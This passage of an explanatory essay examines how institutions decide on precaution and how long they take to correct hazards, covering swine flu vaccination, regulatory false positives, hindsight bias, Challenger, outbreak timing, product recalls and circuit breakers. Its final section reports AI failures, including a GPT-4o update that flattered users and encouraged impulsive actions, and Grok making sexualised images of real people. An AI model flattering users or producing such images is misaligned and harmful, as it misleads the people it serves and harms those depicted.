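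Officials suspended the programme in December because they feared the swine flu vaccine was linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated by then. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The federal health department had spent over $100 million and state and local agencies about $24 million, and the lawsuits that followed probably cost another $100 million.

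The action threshold helps to separate the bad outcome from the quality of the decision. The budget was $135 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the threshold was

135 million / 1,950 million = about 7%

The threshold rises to about 11% if we use the eventual cost of about $225 million instead. It is much lower if we count lives rather than dollars. Vaccinating everybody might have caused 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, at the reported death rate, about 110 deaths. Preventing half the deaths of the 1968 flu pandemic would have saved 16,500 people, so the threshold is 110 divided by 16,500, or about 0.7%.

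Scientists at the time thought a pandemic was more than 7% likely, partly because no new strain had ever been known to appear without causing a major epidemic. That record probably misled them, because a strain that infected a few hundred people and died out would usually have gone unnoticed. Even so, a careful estimate could well have been above 7%. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many lives were at stake.

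The officials' mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. At a meeting in March, one adviser suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, the head of the federal disease control agency and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because too many people might fall ill before the vaccine reached them. They had reason to worry, since health workers in the 1957 pandemic had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

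But unnecessary injections can harm people, while unused vaccine only wastes money, so starting the injections should have required stronger evidence than ordering the vaccine. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March, moved it to local clinics and decided in advance what evidence would start the injections. British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms while two had none. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. A test on six people can't rule out a pandemic, but these results were a reason to hold back the injections while the vaccine was being distributed.

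### How often alarms are false

For the same chapter, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find regulations that had turned out to be unnecessary. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from a few books and articles. A case counted as a false positive only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The reviewers relied first on international scientific panels, then on national bodies, and on journal articles where neither had reported.

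| Category | Cases | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government took regulatory action |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critics considered one kind of harm and left out another |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another |
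| False positive | 4 | Governments acted and the risk was not real |

The four false positives were swine flu, an American decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, the cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, and the reluctance to allow irradiation of food to kill germs. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

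Four false positives out of 88 cases may make false positives look rarer than they are, because only 32 cases were settled as either real risks or false positives. Four of those 32, or one in eight, were false. If all 32 unresolved cases also proved false, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. That upper limit is rough, since governments had not regulated all the unresolved risks.

Some warnings may never be settled, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens.

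Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the same count six years earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In a sharp reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to test the precautionary principle against its record but argued that the criteria labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" without any demonstrated harm. For example, they treated deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why so few false positives were found.

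The published list partly supports Cox, because it puts monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, in the same category as asbestos in schools. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they are confident that there would still be few genuine false positives.

Even if every case were classified correctly, the 88 cases would not show how often false alarms occur, because they are complaints about regulation, not a random sample of regulations. Companies that sell a hazardous product have a motive to call its regulation needless, and Hansen and Tickner cite evidence that some companies have recruited scientists to do so. Such complaints would add real risks to the list, and pointless rules that nobody complained about would be missing from it.

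The reviewers were studying regulation, so they were right to leave out the 11 unregulated alarms, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. But an official with a new warning needs to know how often similar warnings prove correct. To estimate that, the official needs the warnings that governments rightly ignored as much as the others.

Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives may do less lasting damage than missed hazards, because regulators can correct them quickly. The swine flu programme fits this pattern, since it was over within a year, but food irradiation is a counterexample. American regulators withdrew their approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. By 1981, the World Health Organization had concluded that irradiated food was safe at the doses it reviewed. A needless restriction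 can last for years, and people who fall ill from germs that irradiation would have killed are unlikely to know that a regulation was involved.

### Judging without hindsight

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this by presenting their bridge case to 76 Stanford students in recordings of about 30 minutes. Of these students, 25 acted as a planning committee and decided whether the city should hire the winter operator. The other 51 acted as jurors and learned that the city had not hired one and that in the first winter a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, flooding a bakery. Both groups heard nearly identical testimony and had to apply the 10% threshold.

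Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) found the city liable for not hiring one. About half of the jurors had heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes. This instruction made almost no difference, as 56% of the jurors who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest.

Based on the testimony, the committee was probably right. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, and a flood also required something to block the bridge.

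The experiment had limits. The students did not deliberate as a real jury would, the jurors received no instruction on the burden of proof, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Warnings about hindsight may also work better in another form. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reported promising results from an instruction to jurors.

Outcomes should not always be ignored, though. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats them as a possible source of evidence about the earlier risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 5% or 20%. A flood in the first winter makes it 80% likely that the higher figure was correct. That is a good reason to hire an operator now, but not to blame the city, which had to decide without that evidence.

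An investigator can guard against hindsight by listing only what the institution knew on each date, including comparable warnings that had come to nothing. If a regulator had received 200 similar reports and six had proved correct, a new one had about a 3% chance of being right. Ignoring it was reasonable if the threshold for acting was a 10% chance, but a mistake if the threshold was 1%. The investigator should base that threshold on the consequences officials could have estimated at the time, because the final death toll will otherwise influence it too.

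The list for the March 1976 swine flu decision would contain the Fort Dix cases, the resemblance to the 1918 virus and the record of earlier strains, but not the later Guillain-Barré cases or the absence of an epidemic that winter. Officials could compare the cladding on English tower blocks with other materials in the same test report, so the warning about the aluminium panels stood out even without knowledge of Grenfell. American car safety investigations also provide a base rate, since just over half of those that NHTSA closed between 2009 and 2021 led to a recall.

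The European Environment Agency asked contributors to the first volume of its case histories to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That was sensible, but the contributors had no warnings that proved wrong for comparison. A stricter method, modelled on Kamin and Rachlinski's committee, is to give the records up to a certain date to people who do not know the outcome. This could work for an obscure product recall, but almost everyone able to judge the 737 MAX file has heard of the crashes.

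### Waiting for information or acting first

The threshold so far compares acting with never acting. Often the alternative is to act later, with better information. Suppose that an investigation will settle whether the hazard is real, and that a real hazard would do harm D in the meantime. Waiting saves C if the hazard is not real and costs D if it is. Acting at once is then better only when

p > C / (C + D)

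Suppose acting on a false warning would cause 100 units of harm, and acting on a true one would prevent 900. Acting is then better than never acting if the warning has more than a 10% chance of being true. But if a short investigation would settle the question and allow only 100 units of harm in the meantime, acting immediately is better than waiting only if that chance is above 50%. This is the best argument for patience, and it depends on getting answers quickly. When harm doubles every few days, as in an epidemic, waiting soon allows nearly all the harm that acting would have prevented, and the advantage of waiting disappears.

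Waiting for an answer also makes sense only if it could change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer set two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, should treat without testing above the upper one, and should test only between them. A National Academies discussion of diagnostic tests gives the example of a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat at 76%, the test only takes up time.

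Defenders of precaution can reply that many actions are reversible. A regulator that grounds an aircraft during an investigation can lift the order afterward, so a needless grounding loses only those days of flights. C and D then cover the same period, and if both build up steadily, the length of the investigation cancels out of the threshold, leaving the regulator to compare one day's lost flights with one day's risk. Vaccination is irreversible, so an institution must weigh the full loss from acting needlessly against the risk from a few weeks of waiting.

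The European Environment Agency advises avoiding "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern. Its case histories support this most strongly where the companies responsible for the hazard were slow or obstructive. A promise of better information is unreliable if the company that has the information gains from delay.

Critics object that caution can distort the evidence. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Chemical Risk Assessment and Benefit-Cost Analysis Compatible?* warns that even one safety factor, a margin added to a risk estimate, can turn a rule meant to reduce risk into one that increases it. Margins also multiply, so an assessor who doubles the estimate at each of five steps gets a result 32 times too high. To avoid counting the same caution twice, officials who want to be cautious should estimate the probability as accurately as they can, then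 act at a lower probability when the potential harm is greater.

Precaution also works less well when the remedy has dangers of its own. According to the National Academies, the protective value of cautious risk estimates depends on whether a suspected hazard can be removed without creating significant new risks. In the 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the formation of nitrosamines. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

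## Finding the slow stage and shortening it

A reviewer who concludes that an institution took too long to act still has to find out which stage caused the delay, because each stage needs a different remedy.

### Warnings that stop below the people who decide

Recognition can take years even when an institution has the evidence. Staff may not pass a warning on, or may have seen it so often that they no longer treat it as one. Both happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and in cold weather they became too stiff to seal quickly. The rings were not designed to erode at all, but hot gas had eroded one as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

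*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, responded to that evidence. When they found damage, they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and flew again. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, and each safe landing seemed to show that a little more was acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular account that they broke them to keep to a schedule. This makes the problem harder to correct, because more reviews of the same kind would probably have approved the same flights.

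The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the argument.

The engineers' case looked weak partly because the discussion compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. NASA already had the data and could have found this pattern by including the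 undamaged flights.

### Timing the detection of outbreaks

Officials can guard against gradually lowered standards by setting a fixed target before an event and measuring every case against it. The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks, for example, allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible authority, and seven more days to complete the early response. That response consists of seven actions, including sending investigators and confirming the cause in a laboratory.

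Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to time 41 past outbreaks and similar events (*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, 2023). The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) covers 148 outbreaks. Thailand has since timed every event that met its national criteria over 18 months (*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*).

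| Source | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 7-1-7 Alliance, 18 countries | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The last column is low partly because it counts only outbreaks in which a country met every part of the target. If a country met each part 85% of the time and the failures were unrelated, it would meet the whole target in only 61% of outbreaks. Officials in the five-country study chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, so the table does not show that Thailand is twice as fast as the other countries.

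7-1-7 counts time from when the outbreak emerges, which for a new disease means when the first patient's symptoms begin. That is earlier than the first warning sign, so the total includes time when nobody could have known about the outbreak. But starting there also prevents a country with poor surveillance from looking fast just because its warnings arrive late.

Notification, the stage after detection, starts when someone first records the event and ends when the report reaches an authority that can act on it. In the five countries, this took a median of zero days and a maximum of 24. Officials traced 14 of the 32 causes of late notification to districts, states and other levels between the clinic and the national government. Detection was slower, with a median of six days and a maximum of 157. The most common cause of late detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Median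 detection time was six days for viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, and 38 days for diseases spread by insects and similar carriers.

Targets like this work well for locating a delay, but there is weaker evidence that they shorten it. Advocates cite Uganda, which took about six weeks to detect an Ebola outbreak in 2022 and another nine days to complete the early response. (The presentation from IANPHI (2023), an association of public health institutes, gives 46 days for detection, although its own dates are 43 days apart.) Officials used 7-1-7 to look for weak points, and when Ebola returned in 2025 they detected it in 10 days and began to respond within one day, according to Global Health NOW (2026).

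Comparing two outbreaks can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of having just fought the same disease. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, which covers 81 Ugandan outbreaks between 2018 and 2022, found that the two best predictors of speed were frequent experience with similar outbreaks and whether the disease was a viral haemorrhagic fever. Ebola is a viral haemorrhagic fever that Uganda had faced repeatedly, so the country would probably have improved somewhat without a target.

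### Waiting to know the cause

Once a company accepts that something is wrong, its managers often want to know why before they act. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, tested this in an experiment with 167 managers from a large American maker of medical devices, and repeated it with 614 people recruited online. Participants were more likely to recall a device when they understood the root cause of its defect, and less likely when a doctor could spot the defect before using the device.

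Some of this patience is reasonable, because knowing the cause can be strong evidence that a hazard is real, as it was for the 737 MAX. But a further study with 372 online participants suggests that cost is also a motive. People who understood the cause expected the recall to cost less, and that expectation explained at least part of their greater willingness to act. A firm that doesn't know which batch is faulty may have to recall everything instead of just that batch. The FDA does not require companies to know the root cause before a recall, as Shah points out in Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018).

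A company can avoid much of this delay by splitting the decision. It can stop shipments and warn users at once, then wait until it knows the cause to decide how many units to recall. The FAA did something similar when it grounded the MD-11 before investigators had explained the crash.

Relying on doctors to notice faults is riskier than it sounds. If 1,000 faulty devices are in hospitals and doctors notice 95% of the faults, 50 devices still reach patients. Whether that is tolerable depends on how badly the fault can hurt someone and whether the 95% figure was measured or only assumed.

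Asking managers to think harder may not speed them up either. Those who scored highly on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, issued fewer recalls, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to look for more information. The experiment could not show whether these managers were too slow or the others too hasty. The case was also hypothetical, so their choices did not affect a career or a share price, as a real recall can.

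### The price of recalling first

Executives who own part of a company lose money when a recall lowers its share price. A study of 2,144 medical device recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015 found that a 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owned was associated with a 26-day delay in starting a recall. The researcher Ujjal Mukherjee, describing the study for the University of Illinois, said the concern also applies to executives whose pay depends on stock options, but the 26-day figure is based only on shares that chief executives already owned.

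These executives may have delayed recalls to protect their wealth, but share prices fell nearly twice as far on average when companies waited three more weeks, and the difference was largest for severe defects. Executives may have waited because they preferred a chance that the problem would go away to a certain loss now. Alternatively, the worst defects may take longest to understand and also frighten investors most, in which case the delay itself may not have caused the larger fall. Companies with a large owner in charge may also differ from others in ways that slow them down, such as having fewer safety staff.

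Car makers seem to have a different reason to wait, which is that another company may announce a recall first. *Hiding in the Herd* examined 3,117 recalls over 48 years with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. It found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and had 7.6 recalls after the first, so about one recall in 12 led a cluster. The share-price penalty was up to 67% larger for the company that led a cluster than for one that followed.

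At the top of that range, a recall that would cost a leader $100 million in market value would cost a follower $60 million. A company with a recall ready therefore has a motive to wait until a competitor announces one. That motive strengthens the longer it has been since the last cluster ended, because the penalty for going first grows. If every company waits for another, drivers keep using defective cars that several manufacturers are already prepared to recall.

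Recalls can cluster even if companies are not waiting for each other. Several car makers may buy the same faulty part, or one company's recall may rightly prompt engineers at other companies to check their own cars. The difference in stock-market penalties makes deliberate waiting plausible, but showing it directly would require knowing when each company was ready to act.

### Compulsory dates and penalties

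The FDA collects awareness dates from companies, but NHTSA, the car safety regulator, does not. In a release from the Mendoza School of Business, Wowak, one of the researchers who studied the clusters, argued that awareness dates make delaying harder because they let the FDA measure the real delay. Wowak also argued that the same rule might stop car makers from hiding their recalls among others.

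On the averages reported earlier, medical products are recalled much faster than cars, but the date requirement shouldn't get credit for the whole difference. The FDA must also approve many medical products before sale, and it inspects the factories, while NHTSA does neither before cars go on sale. NHTSA also gets some information late. Damavandi and Astvansh explain that it receives complaints from the public immediately, but gets manufacturers' own data on deaths, injuries and property damage at least a quarter after the harm occurred. NHTSA does not yet ask for awareness dates. If it starts, comparing car recalls before and after would be the best test of the requirement's effect.

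A compulsory date also has a weakness, because a company can postpone learning of a defect by not looking for it. *Before It's Too Late* modelled a profit-maximising manufacturer that chooses both how hard to investigate and when to recall, and found support for the model in data from the car industry. A firm that would consider delaying a recall investigates less. It investigates even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall, which is when customers most need an investigation. Delay becomes more attractive when the firm notices the defect early, when publicity would hurt sales more, or when the product earns a lot relative to the cost of recalling it.

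Regulators can close part of this loophole by starting the clock when the first report of the defect enters the company's records, whether or not anyone has read it. To do this, they need the power to inspect those records.

Penalties have to take account of the chance that the regulator never proves the delay. If a company gains G by waiting and the regulator can prove it with probability q, waiting stops being profitable only when

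fine > G / q

In the example above, the follower saves $40 million. If regulators can prove one such delay in four, the fine has to exceed $160 million to deter the delay. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014, the legal maximum at the time, for reporting its ignition switch defect late. A fine should also rise with each day of delay, because a company that already faces a fixed fine pays no larger a fine for waiting another month.

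But large fines for what a company's engineers knew also give the company a reason to let them know less. Penalties therefore work best alongside a required standard of investigation and lower fines for companies that report themselves.

### Deciding before the event

Another way to shorten decision time is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger which action. NHTSA does this in a limited form. It gives each relevant complaint a severity level from 1 to 5, based on how badly the defect could hurt someone and how easily a driver could notice it. A single level 5 complaint is enough for staff to escalate the issue towards a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency formally asks the manufacturer for information. Staff combine lower-level complaints with other evidence before deciding whether to escalate. The trigger only starts an investigation, and the decision to recall comes later.

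Stock exchanges have gone further by making the corrective action itself automatic. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell more than 20% in a day. The following year exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount. The current American rules measure the fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
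|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. The halts are meant to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic.

These rules reduce decision time almost to nothing. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives exact times for the four halts of March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 sent prices down. On 9 March the index crossed the 7% threshold at 9:34:13 a.m., and auctions to restart trading began at 9:49:13. On 16 March it crossed the threshold at 9:30:01, one second after the market opened. The exchanges had agreed on the rule years earlier, so no committee had to meet before trading stopped.

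The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members were judging their own rules. They were the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. The index still finished more than 7% down on three of the four days, though the halts were never meant to prevent a fall.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found harm in the minutes before a trading halt. The paper models a market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model know that a halt will leave them holding shares they cannot sell, so some sell early as the price nears the threshold. Their selling pushes the price down faster and makes the halt more likely, which traders call the magnet effect. The researchers then checked the model's predictions against trading in S&P 500 futures from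 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility, trading and the likelihood of further falls all increased.

These data fit the model but aren't enough on their own to confirm it, because a market that has already fallen 6% would be in turmoil even without a threshold nearby. Separating the effect of the halt from the effect of the bad news depends on the model. The two verdicts are also partly compatible, since a halt can cause early selling and still calm traders once it starts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed effects even after the March 2020 halts. Prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

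China set a poor threshold for the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016. The breaker tripped at a fall of 5%, in a market where prices normally move more than in the United States. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that it halted trading on two of its first four days and that the authorities quickly abolished it. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. Chen advises basing the threshold on how much prices normally move, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020, as the American market approached its threshold.

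Thresholds need updating even if they start out sensible. The SEC, the US securities regulator, records that the original rule stopped trading for an hour when the Dow fell 250 points, which was about 12% in 1988. The exchanges raised the figure to 350 points in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that this was only about 4.5% when the first halt came that October. A percentage threshold avoids this problem because the number of points it represents rises with the index.

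A fixed threshold for halting trading is still affected by changes in how much the market moves. South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8% down for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Seven of the 13 halts in its history came in 2026, by the middle of July, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). More followed, including one on 6 November that The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributed to falling technology shares. An emergency rule that operates this often needs a review, because either the threshold is now too tight or the market has become more dangerous.

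Automatic triggers suit trading because a needless halt ends by itself after 15 minutes. A needless recall of a million cars is much more expensive, and nobody can undo it. Automatic triggers for products are therefore better suited to cheap, reversible steps, such as suspending sales or warning users, while people who can weigh the evidence decide on a full recall. Regulators should also expect a version of the magnet effect. If 50 complaints automatically suspended sales, a manufacturer with 45 would have a strong reason to classify the next few as something else.

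### Reaching what is already in use

After a company orders a car recall, each owner must still read a letter, book a repair and give up the car for a day. If 10% of the owners of unrepaired cars respond each month, 28% of the cars are still dangerous after a year, and repairing 95% of them takes about 28 months. The average car waits ten months. If reminders or home visits raised the monthly rate to 20%, the average wait would fall to five months, which would protect drivers about as much as ordering the recall five months earlier. These rates are invented, and in reality some owners never respond, but they show why a company that was slow to order a recall can still save a lot of time by speeding up the repairs.

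Outbreak responses are similarly easier to start than to finish. In the five-country study, officials began at least one response action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completing all seven actions took a median of eight days, and a median of 31 days for diseases that vaccines can prevent. Some steps have to wait for others, such as a vaccination campaign that cannot begin until a laboratory has confirmed the disease. In the larger collection, the most common obstacle was a lack of resources, which affected 30% of outbreaks.

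Nigeria tried to remove the delay in obtaining money for outbreak responses. According to Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organisation, a meningitis outbreak in the state of Zamfara went 108 days without a response from the national disease control agency, for several reasons. In February 2019 the agency set up a fund it could draw on immediately, with a clear approval process. *Impact of a Newly Established Revolving Outbreak Investigation Fund* (2022) compared 25 events before the change with eight after it, and found that the median time to respond fell from six days to two.

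The evidence for this fund is stronger than for most of the remedies above, because the researchers also timed stages that money should not affect. The median time to notify the agency stayed at one day, and the median time to verify the report stayed at zero. A general improvement in Nigerian public health would probably have shortened at least the notification time. However, there were only eight events, all within nine months of the fund's creation, when officials were likely to be paying attention to it. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* recommends placing emergency money with districts and regions as well, so that local officials do not have to wait several days for approval.

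Implementation is easiest when nobody is using the product yet. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its sender, designed to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. In May 2026, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed HAWK among the schemes still in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. The company's AI model had found it in about 60 hours of work. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

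The real delay was longer than a day, because Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, 29 to 58 days before they withdrew. Part of that time went on checking the result and coordinating the announcement. The delay could be counted from even earlier, because two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow such an attack. But they had not found one that worked, so their paper justified further research but hardly a withdrawal.

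Even two months is short compared with car recalls, for several reasons. One is that the attack was easy to confirm. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic released a program that could recover a working key for a small test version of HAWK in under four hours on a large server, then use the key to sign a message that the official software accepted. Anthropic published another result the same day, on a weakened form of a widely used cipher, but without a complete demonstration, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

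HAWK's designers also had little to gain from waiting. Doubling the key size would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete with other candidates. One of the designers, Leo Ducas, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that they had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. They withdrew HAWK even though the full-size versions were still impractical to attack.

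Above all, no customer had to do anything, because browsers and banks had not yet adopted HAWK. If they had, its designers could have announced the flaw just as quickly, but the danger would have lasted until programmers replaced HAWK in every product that used it.

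## How long companies and governments have taken to correct AI failures

Most AI systems run on their developer's own computers or in vehicles the developer owns, so the company can correct every copy itself. Implementing a correction often takes days, whereas in a car recall it can take years. Recognizing a failure and deciding to correct it sometimes takes longer, and can take most of a year when a regulator or parliament has to force the correction.

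### Six failures and their dates

| Failure | First warning | Awareness date | Corrective action | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | 13 October, when the regulator says it received the full video | 24 October, permits suspended | 22 days |
| A GPT-4o update flatters users | Before launch on 24 April 2025 | Before launch | 29 April, earlier version restored | At least 5 days |
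| Waymo robotaxis drive on past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | By October, day not published | 17 November, new software in all vehicles | 56 days |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people on X | 25 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 | By 15 January, according to X | 21 days |
| A remote worker wrongly tells a Waymo robotaxi it can pass a school bus | 12 January 2026 | Not published | None on record by 3 March | Unknown |
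| X shows age-restricted pornography to unverified accounts | Not published | Not published | By 14 October 2026 | Unknown |

The shortest measured delay was at OpenAI, which could simply restore an earlier version of its model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. As an interim measure, they changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation late that night. On Monday they started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI therefore took three days to recognize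 the problem, about one day to decide to restore the earlier version and about another day to do so.

Those five days start at the launch, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had already said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI has not said when the testers raised their doubts, so the full delay is unknown. Overruling them was not plainly unreasonable, because their remarks were vague and some testers were more worried about tone than flattery. OpenAI's failure to test for excessive flattery before release is harder to excuse, because its staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

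California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of the company's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department said that the video it saw on 3 October ended before the dragging, and that it received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this at the time. If the department was right, half of the delay passed before the regulator had the main evidence.

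### The Waymo recall

The Waymo dates are more detailed because they come from the chronology the company filed with its recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed new software that changed how its robotaxis predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes treated a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the robotaxi drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

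Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee ordered a correction outside the normal release schedule. Recognition and decision together took 38 days. Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November, so implementation took another 18 days. Some of that time was a precaution, since a staged release limits the damage if the correction is itself faulty.

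The recall itself did not make the vehicles safer, because all 3,067 had received the new software by 17 November. Waymo decided on the recall 15 days later, on 2 December, and filed the report on 10 December. The delay was 56 days up to the last software update, but would be 79 days if measured up to the filing.

The 56-day figure also depends on treating the hazard as one particular software fault. Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles passed its stopped buses. Five of these came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved vehicles that hadn't yet received the update, but that can't explain two more cases that the district reported in January 2026.

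NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by America's transport accident investigators, describes a failure on 12 January. A Waymo robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a message asking a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms.

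If the hazard is defined as Waymo vehicles passing school buses for any reason, it was still present on 14 January, 114 days after the first known case. This broader definition is better for judging whether children were safe, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whichever part of the system fails. The narrower definition, which covers only the fault the engineers had found, is fairer to them because they did correct it.

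Waymo could have guarded against both causes by temporarily pausing service at the times when buses collect and drop off students, as the school district asked. The company refused, saying that its updated vehicles did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That claim may have some merit, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and no collisions had occurred. But a pause of a few hours a day would have cost Waymo little and been easy to reverse, and it would have protected students from faults that nobody had yet found.

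### Grok on X

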